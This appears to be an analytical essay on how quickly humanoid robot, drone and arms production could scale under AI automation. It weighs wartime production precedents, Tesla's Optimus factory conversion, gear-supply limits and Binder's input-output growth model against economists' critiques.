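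|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 42 |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 |

They distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since customers use them for inspection and security work. Chinese makers have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent on quadrupeds, and the cheapest now cost about $1,600.

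They then looked at how much faster output grew after past demand shocks. The last column, which divides the growth factor after the shock by the one before, is worked out from their figures:

| Case | Growth factor before | Growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
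| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| American and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks multiply growth factors by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, a range that excludes rubber and drones. They apply this range to robots. Output of quadruped robots now grows 2.3-fold a year, so a shock would raise this to between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold. Output would then double every five to seven months, though they give five to eight. For robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, they expect output to double every 10 to 16 months.

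For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when output is about 200,000 a year and doubling every nine months, an annual growth factor of 2.5. The shock raises that factor to between 3.5 and 5.5. Over three years, output grows 44-fold to 170-fold, to between 9 million and 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

The ratio does not seem to carry over well from one product to another. For synthetic rubber, the range of 1.4 to 2.2 would have predicted at most an 11-fold rise over three years, but growth of 4.65-fold a year gives a 100-fold rise. For FPV drones, the range would have predicted growth of at least 1.55-fold a year, but actual growth was 1.32-fold.

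The effect of a shock also depends on what was limiting output beforehand. In the late 1930s, American aircraft makers grew slowly because they had few orders, so large orders could speed them up a great deal. If a product's output is already growing fast and its suppliers are struggling, more orders mostly add to the backlog. Humanoids are probably somewhere in between. Most customers have no productive use for them yet, which leaves room for a jump in demand, but multiplying a growth factor of 2.5 by 2.2 gives 5.5, which none of the six cases reached.

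The figures also depend on what forecasters count. Deliveries of FPV drones to Ukraine's army rose tenfold in a year, while world drone output barely sped up, presumably because the world total includes the many drones Chinese factories already made for hobbyists. A forecaster who modelled robots on Ukraine's workshops would get a far higher estimate than one who used world output.

Applying the post-shock growth factors directly is simpler. Starting from 200,000 humanoids at the end of 2027, three years of growth at the Soviet tank rate gives 1.4 million a year. The American fighter rate gives 4.4 million and the American tank rate 18 million. The range is still wide because these factors vary almost as much as the ratios, but this method doesn't assume that robots will outpace every wartime industry because they were growing quickly beforehand.

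### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also asked what factories and parts the robots would need. Tesla went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production of cars in 8 months. Denain and Rivière think China could realistically build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months if the project were urgent, instead of the usual 10 to 12, and that Western countries usually need two years or more. Refitting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months in the United States. As an example, they say a Ford plant in Louisville switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. This is much faster than the 23 months that car-engine plants needed to switch to aircraft engines in the 1940s, but the Ford plant only had to switch to another kind of car.

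Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 Tesla-sized plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that building the plants would take about 40,000 workers and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. American airframe makers alone added about 880,000 workers between 1940 and 1943, so a labour shortage seems unlikely to stop robot makers at this scale.

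Parts are a tighter limit. A reducer is a set of precision gears that turns the fast, weak rotation of a motor into slow, strong movement at a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, of three main types:

| Reducer | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year if robots took all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (thighs and other load-bearing joints) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
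| Cycloidal (elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave (wrists and fingers) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Planetary and cycloidal reducers limit humanoid production the most. The 2025 capacity for making them would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as factories made. The real limit is lower because other machines, such as industrial robot arms, also need reducers. Capacity for torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would allow about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and capacity for servo motors would allow 4.5 million.

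Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres but don't need the clean rooms that chip makers do, and Chinese firms are investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. With a shock, they think a 10-fold to 30-fold rise is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids. Over three years, that would mean growing 2.2-fold to 3.1-fold a year, a range that includes the 2.8-fold annual growth in American fighter output during the war.

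Todd's billion robots would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current output. Even parts that are plentiful now would run short. At 2 kilowatt-hours of battery per robot, a billion robots would use the world's entire battery output of about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At seven cameras per robot, they would also use all of the world's 7 billion cameras.

Combining the factory and parts limits, Denain and Rivière give these annual rates for the end of 2030, again assuming a shock at the end of 2027:

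| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible with fast expansion | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the ratio method because suppliers and builders would spend much of 2028 creating capacity, leaving only about two years of production at full speed. This forecast deserves more weight than the ratio method's because readers can check each step against the time a factory takes to build or the number of gears a supplier makes. But its highest figures depend on reducer output growing at a wartime pace without a government ordering it.

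### Tesla's converted car line

Tesla has tried the conversion that Todd had in mind. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that the company would stop making the Model S and Model X and use their space at Fremont for its Optimus humanoid robot. The last of these cars left the line in early May, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Workers took the old lines apart in 46 days, according to *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026). On 21 October Tesla told shareholders that its first production-quality robots were coming off the new line, about five and a half months after the last car.

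That is slightly faster than the 6 to 10 months Denain and Rivière allow for a refit, but Tesla replaced nearly all the old equipment, keeping the building and many of the workers. At the shareholder meeting in December, Musk said that Tesla makes nearly all of the new equipment itself, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This spares the company much of the wait for outside toolmakers that delayed aircraft plants in 1941. It must have begun designing the machines well before car production stopped.

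Output is still small. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. Tesla has published no production figures (Tesla Mag, *Optimus*). If "several hundred" means 300, the annual rate is 15,600, about as many humanoids as the world made in 2025.

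Tesla had most of the equipment for building a million robots a year in place by October. But Musk expects to need at least a year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 a week because parts of the design are still changing, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Going from 1,000 a week at the end of 2026 to 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 would be a twentyfold rise. A new plant's output can grow that fast because it starts so low, as it did at the American synthetic rubber plants in 1943.

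Tesla is building a second, larger plant in Austin, Texas, with a planned capacity of 10 million robots a year, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*. Making that many robots would, by Denain and Rivière's estimate, use most of the reducers the world could make in 2030 after a successful demand shock.

Other firms have made humanoids without taking over a car line. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that China's Unitree has shipped thousands of robots and sells its G1 model from about $16,000. That is close to the $10,000 that Todd expected only after a thousandfold rise in output. However, the G1 is small and does much less than a human worker. Electrek considers XPeng, a Chinese car maker, and Boston Dynamics, which the car maker Hyundai owns, at least as far along as Tesla.

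### Would anyone want that many?

Todd argues that humanoid robots would sell in enormous numbers if they cost under $1 an hour and could replace people in most physical jobs. He assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 to make and that each doubling of output cuts this by 20 percent, as happened with solar power. Ten doublings would bring the cost down to about $10,000. A robot that lasts three years and works round the clock would then cost about 40 cents an hour, plus 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to fall about threefold each year and become negligible within six years.

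He says this applies only to robots that can really replace workers. Clumsy robots would sell less well, and regulators might insist that robots be safer than people, as they have with self-driving cars. Tesla's robots are still far from meeting that condition. Lambert reports that most stay inside the company for testing, training and data collection, and that the few at work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and generate training data. But warehouse and light factory work needs less dexterity, so demand could grow a good deal before robots match human hands.

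Car makers would also have to want to stop making cars. Tesla lost little by giving up two models that sold in small numbers. If firms converted half of the world's car plants, cars would become scarce and expensive, and the remaining plants would be very profitable. In 1941 no American car company would convert while its rivals kept making cars, and the government had to stop them all at once. Todd responds that converting half the plants would still yield half a billion robots a year. This addresses how many robots could be made, but not why the owners of those plants would convert them.

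### Suppliers, hands and wear

One reader told Todd that the factory is rarely the bottleneck, because car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, who have their own suppliers, and a shortage of one part can stop production. The reader added that cars are simple compared with robots, whose many joints need fine tolerances and individual calibration, and expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years. Kokotajlo disagreed in his exchange with Todd's readers, arguing that cars and robots both consist of motors, batteries, sensors and electronics, and that the real difficulty was software.

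Tesla's experience supports part of each argument. Its robots are no longer hand-built, and it reached hundreds a week within months, so 20 years looks much too long. But The Information found that suppliers could not maintain quality at high volume and that misaligned parts reached the assembly line. Tesla also depends on rare-earth magnets from China. Infobae reports that Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoid robots existed.

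Robot hands are a hardware problem as well as a software one. Fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate things and tough enough to survive constant use. A Tesla engineer said in October that the hand was among the hardest parts, along with custom gears whose reliability still worried the company. Denain and Rivière warned in April that gears for fingers are much smaller than other reducers, so existing suppliers might not be able to make enough. They count about 50 actuators, the motors that move joints, in each Optimus hand. If most makers chose such complex hands, each robot might need three times as many reducers, and the maximum number of robots that could be built would fall accordingly. Simpler grippers avoid the problem, and better software has already let some robots do precise work with them.

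Wear matters even more for the economics. Todd allows a third of a robot's price each year for maintenance. Another reader objected that a car used 20 hours a day would need about 22 times the upkeep of an ordinary one, or 220 percent of its price every year. At that rate, maintaining a $10,000 robot would cost about $2.50 an hour. The total cost would still be under $3 an hour, far below wages in rich countries, so high maintenance costs alone would not remove the demand for robots.

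A short working life could make robots much more expensive per hour of work. Musk said that one of the tasks still ahead was to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. A $10,000 robot that works continuously costs about $14 an hour before repairs if it lasts a month, compared with 40 cents if it lasts three years. Short lives would also undo much of the gain from mass production, because a plant that makes a million robots a year can keep 3 million at work if each lasts three years, but only about 83,000 if each lasts a month.

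## How fast an automated economy could change what it makes

A converted car plant still depends on people to build its machines, provide its gears and wire its power supply. If robots could do that work too, this could cause the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar (2025) described in what they called a rough research note for Forethought.

They expect a tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour, the first of their three stages. It would come from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best (twofold), running ordinary firms as well as the top ones (threefold) and moving office workers into manual jobs (twofold). These factors are guesses, and the first two probably overlap, since good management is part of what makes the best workers productive. For the last stage, nanotechnology, they use animals as a guide to the eventual limit on growth speed. Rat populations can double in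 about six weeks and fruit-fly populations in days.

For the second stage, in which robot factories build more of themselves, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. In 2022, American manufacturing produced a little less than half the value of its own buildings and machines, so reproducing that stock would take about two years. They cut this to a year or less because they expect AI to run the plants better. But manufacturing output also includes goods such as shoes and toothpaste, which can't be used to build more factories. A better estimate has to track what each industry needs from the others, as Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to do.

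### An economy that copies itself

Binder uses input-output tables, the official statistics that show what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he projected American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used his method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

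Suppose an industry uses 50 cents of materials and energy for each dollar of yearly output and needs 80 cents' worth of equipment, a tenth of which wears out each year. Replacing the worn-out equipment costs 8 cents, leaving 42 cents for expansion. The industry can therefore grow by 0.42 / 0.80, or about 53% a year. If it ran its equipment for longer hours and needed only 60 cents' worth, it could grow by about 73% a year.

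*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's online series, does this calculation for 398 American industries at once, using tables for 2017. The result is the highest rate, r, at which every industry can grow together while supplying all the others. Doubling takes ln 2 / r years. The table adds one complication at a time, for plants that run day and night with normal stops for maintenance:

| Complication added | r per year | Doubling time (months) |
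|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.85 | 10 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 11 |
| Mining and energy become dearer | 0.70 | 12 |
| Factories take time to build | 0.59 | 14 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 |

In this calculation, robots and their computers, at $30,000 each, lower r only from 0.85 to 0.79, and at ten times that cost r would still be 0.46. Energy is a more serious constraint. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar power with batteries, would lower r from 0.79 to about 0.5 at projected 2030 costs.

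These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's American economy is far from that mix. The next table gives some of the largest differences, as shares of output:

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | | 1.4% |

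The shares use current prices, which would change a great deal during the transition. Even so, an economy that devotes about 1 percent of its output to machinery can't start doubling every year just because labour has become free.

### The transition from today's economy

In the simplest version of the transition, an automated sector starts from nothing inside the existing economy. It reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at rate r. It also receives a share s of the rest of the economy's output Y, which stays constant. Its capital then grows by rK + sY a year, and after t years

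K = (sY / r) · (e^(rt) − 1).

Let k be the capital-output ratio, the value of all buildings and equipment divided by a year's output. Total output has doubled when the new sector's capital can produce as much as the old economy, which happens when K = kY. Solving for t gives

t = (1/r) · ln(1 + r·k/s).

If r is 0.56, the rate with robot costs at today's working hours, k is 3, a common round figure for the United States, and s is 13 percent, roughly the share of American GDP that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, then r·k/s is 12.9. The natural logarithm of 1 + r·k/s is 2.63, and dividing that by r shows that total output doubles after 4.7 years.

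If the sector received only 2.3 percent of output, the share four technology companies are spending on buildings and equipment this year, doubling would take 7.7 years instead of 4.7. The delay would be only three years, even though investment would be more than four fifths lower, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output. Raising r, the speed at which the sector copies itself, from 0.56 to 1.12 would cut the 4.7 years to 2.9. That speed therefore matters more than how much outside money the sector gets.

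A ratio of 3 is pessimistic because it includes houses and shops, and machine makers need less capital per dollar of output. But more importantly, the formula is optimistic because it assumes the 13 percent can buy whatever the new sector needs. Much of that money now pays for houses, and house builders can't supply lathes.

Binder therefore also modelled the transition industry by industry, with 71 sectors. In the model, a planner decides at each moment how much each sector produces, up to its installed capacity, and which sectors get new capacity. Foreign trade doesn't change, and the planner must keep supplying everything people consume today but can put all other output into growth.

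Sectors grow at very different speeds. Machinery and primary metals double within months, because they start so small, and construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important sectors, since they are already large and need a lot of capital for each unit of output. Everything else uses energy, so their output is a reasonable measure of how far the whole economy has grown:

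| Utilities output | Free labour, today's hours | Paid-for robots, today's hours | Paid-for robots, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Eight times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Running existing plants day and night saves nearly two years, more than making robots free would. In 1940, American arms plants turned to this kind of slack first, and plants with robots could use it without recruiting a night shift. The first doubling is the slowest because the planner spends much of it enlarging the machinery and metals industries. With day-and-night operation, the third doubling takes little more than a year, which is close to the maximum rate.

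The number of robots in the model passes 20 million after about four years. Binder doesn't expect robots to limit growth. He finds that total broadly in line with the 5 to 15 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière think plausible by 2030 after a demand shock.

### Construction delays and saving

These results assume that a new power station works as soon as the planner has spent the resources to build it. To correct this, Binder's model can add a fixed delay between spending the resources and using any new capital. The next table shows how many years utilities take to double with this delay, for different limits on the share of output that the planner may invest. It assumes that all plants run day and night.

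| Share available for investment | No delay | Half a year | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A half-year delay adds 1.7 years to the first doubling, more than three times the delay itself, because each round of building has to wait for the one before. New power stations, for example, need turbines, which need new turbine factories, which need new machine tools.

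The delays in the table are averages over all the money spent on a project. If a builder spends evenly over the two years it takes to build a factory, the average dollar is spent one year before the factory produces anything. A one-year delay therefore corresponds to a two-year build, and a half-year delay to a one-year build, which is good current practice. American aircraft plants took 31 months on average to reach full operation in the 1940s. If industry built no faster than that, the first doubling would take roughly as long as in the last column, or longer.

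The investment share matters less than delays. Raising it above about 70 percent makes no difference, because the machinery and construction industries can't absorb more. Even at 20 percent, utilities double in under six years if there are no delays. Countries have managed to spend far more than that on major wars, 35 to 45 percent of output, though a peacetime public might object to saving even 50 percent while its consumption stood still. In the model, consumption can also rise, but only after a year, because several industries today sell their whole surplus to consumers and have nothing left to expand with.

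### Why old factories add so little

The United States already has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, most of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of. In the model, a planner can close down capital in any sector and recover part of its value as steel, machinery or usable floor space. Even with an unrealistically high recovery rate, utilities double at most a few months sooner.

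Most capital makes things that people need, so the planner can't redirect it without lowering living standards. Most of the capital that could be spared is housing, which is poorly suited to factory production. Stopping the production of cars and other durable goods, as the American government did in 1942, also has a negligible effect in the model, because these goods make up less than 2 percent of its consumption. That figure looks low, since Americans spend about a tenth of their consumption budget on durable goods, though imports and retailers' margins account for much of that spending.

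In *Displaced Capital* (2001), the economists Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro measured how much value equipment lost when it was sold from aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s, after the Cold War. They found that, even after allowing for age, the equipment sold on average for about 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. More specialised equipment sold for less.

These prices probably understate how useful the machines would be in an emergency. They come from a market with few buyers, at a time when arms makers were shrinking, and a lathe that sells for a quarter of its replacement cost can still cut metal. But the prices suggest that a high recovery rate is unrealistic for specialised equipment, and even a high rate brings little benefit in the model.

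Conversion was far more useful in the 1940s than this result suggests. American planners wanted particular products within two or three years, and car makers had trucks, engines and engineers suited to some of them. Binder's planner instead wants to double the supply of electricity, and closed shops can't be converted into power stations.

### Testing the assumptions

Binder assumes that AI and robots can do all the work of production from the first day. He doesn't claim that this is close, and writes that current systems are still well short of general human ability and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that the hardware is already good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons also operate with them.

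Such arms show that a machine under skilled control can do delicate work, but not that millions of cheap ones would survive years of factory use, a problem Tesla is struggling with. Human workers would have to fill the gaps during the transition, and Binder expects factories to hire more people at first. An early boom could also shorten the transition, because the economy would be making more machinery and electricity by the time full automation arrived. Binder leaves out both effects.

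*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) concludes that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has shown very little about how likely it is. This is fair, and Binder partly concedes it in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that this forecast may be right.

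The assumption of a perfect planner is more questionable. This planner knows every industry's capacity, never orders the wrong machine and builds each factory in time for the next one. The United States came closest to this with the Controlled Materials Plan, which covered three metals and took until 1943 to work. Real investors would bid against one another for the same machine tools, which is why Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. High prices attract investment, and a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But high prices don't ensure that parts arrive together, and toolmakers who expect the boom to end may refuse to expand. The times in the tables are therefore close to the fastest that these production methods allow.

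The 71 sectors are also very broad. The model treats machinery as one sector, so it can't show a shortage of gas turbines alongside a surplus of packaging machines, although turbine buyers today wait years for delivery. Commenting online as djbinder, Binder doubts that chip production would hold back growth, but he accepts that the model could miss such a shortage if chips are part of a larger sector. The planner also can't import more machines than the country does now. A country that automated first could probably buy many from abroad and expand faster than the model predicts, but there would be few to buy if every industrial country expanded at once.

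### Better methods than those of 2017

Using the production methods of 2017 makes the estimates too slow, because firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes how firms could change them. They could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and AI managers could close some of the gap between average plants and the best ones. Firms could also build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, since a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.

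An automated economy could also return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers per ton than a modern one, but less machinery. Robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 percent of today's wage, so the old mill might be the better choice. Binder compared production methods for 97 goods, using tables from five years between 1947 and 2017, and used a program to choose the cheapest method for each. Combining these changes, he estimates r at between 1 and 2, or a doubling every four to eight months.

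The changes he is surest of have a much smaller effect. Removing what only human workers need and building as fast as the best current projects raises r to 0.88. Some of the larger gains depend on how far engineers can cut the cost of each kind of equipment, which nobody has studied in detail.

Construction delays also reduce the gains. If new capital starts work only after L years, the actual growth rate g satisfies

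g = r · e^(−gL).

A half-year delay cuts an r of 0.6 to 0.47, a loss of about a fifth, and an r of 2 to 1.13, a loss of more than two fifths. When each factory can quickly pay for another, growth depends mainly on how long the next one takes to open. Better methods therefore help most where factories are also built faster.

### Tasks that machines cannot do

Some economists doubt that growth could come anywhere near these rates, because people may have to go on doing some tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how far such weak links would hold back output. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share c of costs, output rises by a factor of

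(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Half of all wages, or about a third of GDP, pays for work that someone could do at a computer. With their preferred σ of 0.5, doing all of that work infinitely well would raise output by only 50 percent, because the other two thirds would hold it back.

They also consider an economy in which machines do 95 percent of tasks infinitely well and never learn to do the rest. Output then rises 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only 2.7-fold if σ is 0.25. After that, output grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, a rate they put at about half a percent a year.

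Binder replies that automation frees people to do the remaining tasks. If 5 workers in every 100 do the work that no machine can do, and robots take over the other 95 jobs, all 100 people can do that work, so output can grow 20-fold before there are too few workers for it. This holds even if σ is zero, when Jones and Tonetti's formula gives no gain because it keeps every worker in the same job. By the time production has grown 20-fold, he adds, engineers will probably have automated the last tasks too.

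The reply works better for some tasks than for others. Jones and Tonetti list rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia through the night. Factories can expand without more kindergarten teachers, but they need wiring, and an office worker needs years to become an electrician. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to be able to direct untrained people through such work. If it can't, a shortage of one skill could slow the first doublings, well before the economy reaches the 20-fold limit.

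The two sides differ most about timing. In a simulation that extends past trends in automation, Jones and Tonetti find output per person only 4 percent above its previous path by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060. Output follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not people permanently keep the last 5 percent of tasks, so the slow start comes from the gradual pace of automation. They call the paper very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT how much of each industry's work machines had already taken over. Binder instead simulates an AI that departs from past trends.

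Other economists fall in between. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would be enough to raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not be. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector could be enough for explosive growth. The figure is this low because they assume that the tasks left to humans never hold back the rest. They accept that such bottlenecks exist, but argue that growth could still be explosive if firms automated new tasks fast enough.

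### Switching to arms

Whatever product the planner in the model wants at the end of the period, such as electricity or shoes, its early decisions would hardly change. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway. A driver on a long journey heads for the motorway first, even if it is slightly out of the way, and leaves it near the destination. Similarly, a planner with enough time first builds up machinery, metals and construction, uses their output to expand them further, and switches to the wanted product only near the end.

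A small calculation shows what this would mean for arms. Suppose a country's automated industry can either copy itself at rate r or make arms of the same value, and that a war will begin in T years. If it switches to arms τ years before the war, the value of the arms it makes is

K · e^(r(T−τ)) · r · τ,

where K is its capital at the start. The total is largest when τ = 1/r. At an r of 0.56, the planner should start making arms 1.8 years before the war. With five years to prepare, it ends up with arms worth 6.0 times its original capital, compared with 2.8 times if it makes arms from the beginning. With less than 1.8 years, it should make arms at once.

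If the switch itself stops production for a year, the 6.0 falls to 3.5. A later switch idles a larger industry, so a fast-growing economy loses more output for every month of changeover than a slow-growing one does.

The calculation leaves out what rivals do. A country that followed this plan would have a huge industry but few weapons for more than three of the five years. An enemy could attack during that time, so the country would need enough arms from the start to deter one, which would slow its growth somewhat. Its rivals would first see new steel mills, machine-tool plants and power stations, which a country that only wanted to get richer would also build. Once missile plants appeared, the rivals might have less than two years' warning. Waiting could also leave them far behind, since a two-year lead means four times the output if output doubles every year, as Binder points out.

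The switch would probably rely much more on building new plants than on converting old ones. In an economy that doubles every year, more than half of all capital is less than a year old. If a full year's investment went into arms plants, they would make up about half of all capital by the end of that year, even if no existing factory were converted. At 3 percent growth, with 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, a full year's investment would make up only about 8 percent of capital.

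Some weapons need more than general industrial capacity, though. Arms plants need metals, machinery and electronics, which would be the largest industries in such an economy, but they also need explosives, propellant, rocket motors and seekers, which an economy growing as fast as possible would have little reason to make. The American TNT plant in Kentucky, ordered in 2024, should be ready in 2028. Unless AI had cut that building time by more than half, a planner who left such a plant until the last 1.8 years would have shells but no explosive to fill them. At $435 million, building the plant early would cost little for an economy of this size, but planners would have to decide on it years before it seemed necessary.

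Drones would be much easier. A humanoid robot has 20 to 40 powered joints, so an industry that makes 10 million humanoids a year already makes 200 to 400 million motors, along with batteries, cameras and circuit boards. That is enough motors for 50 to 100 million small four-propeller drones, more than ten times what Ukraine planned to buy in 2025. Drone motors are lighter and spin faster than robot motors, so the factories would need new winding machines and tests, and each drone would still need a warhead. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, which is plausible after several doublings. In the first year or two after a switch, it would probably have enormous numbers of drones but few interceptor missiles beyond those it had ordered in advance.
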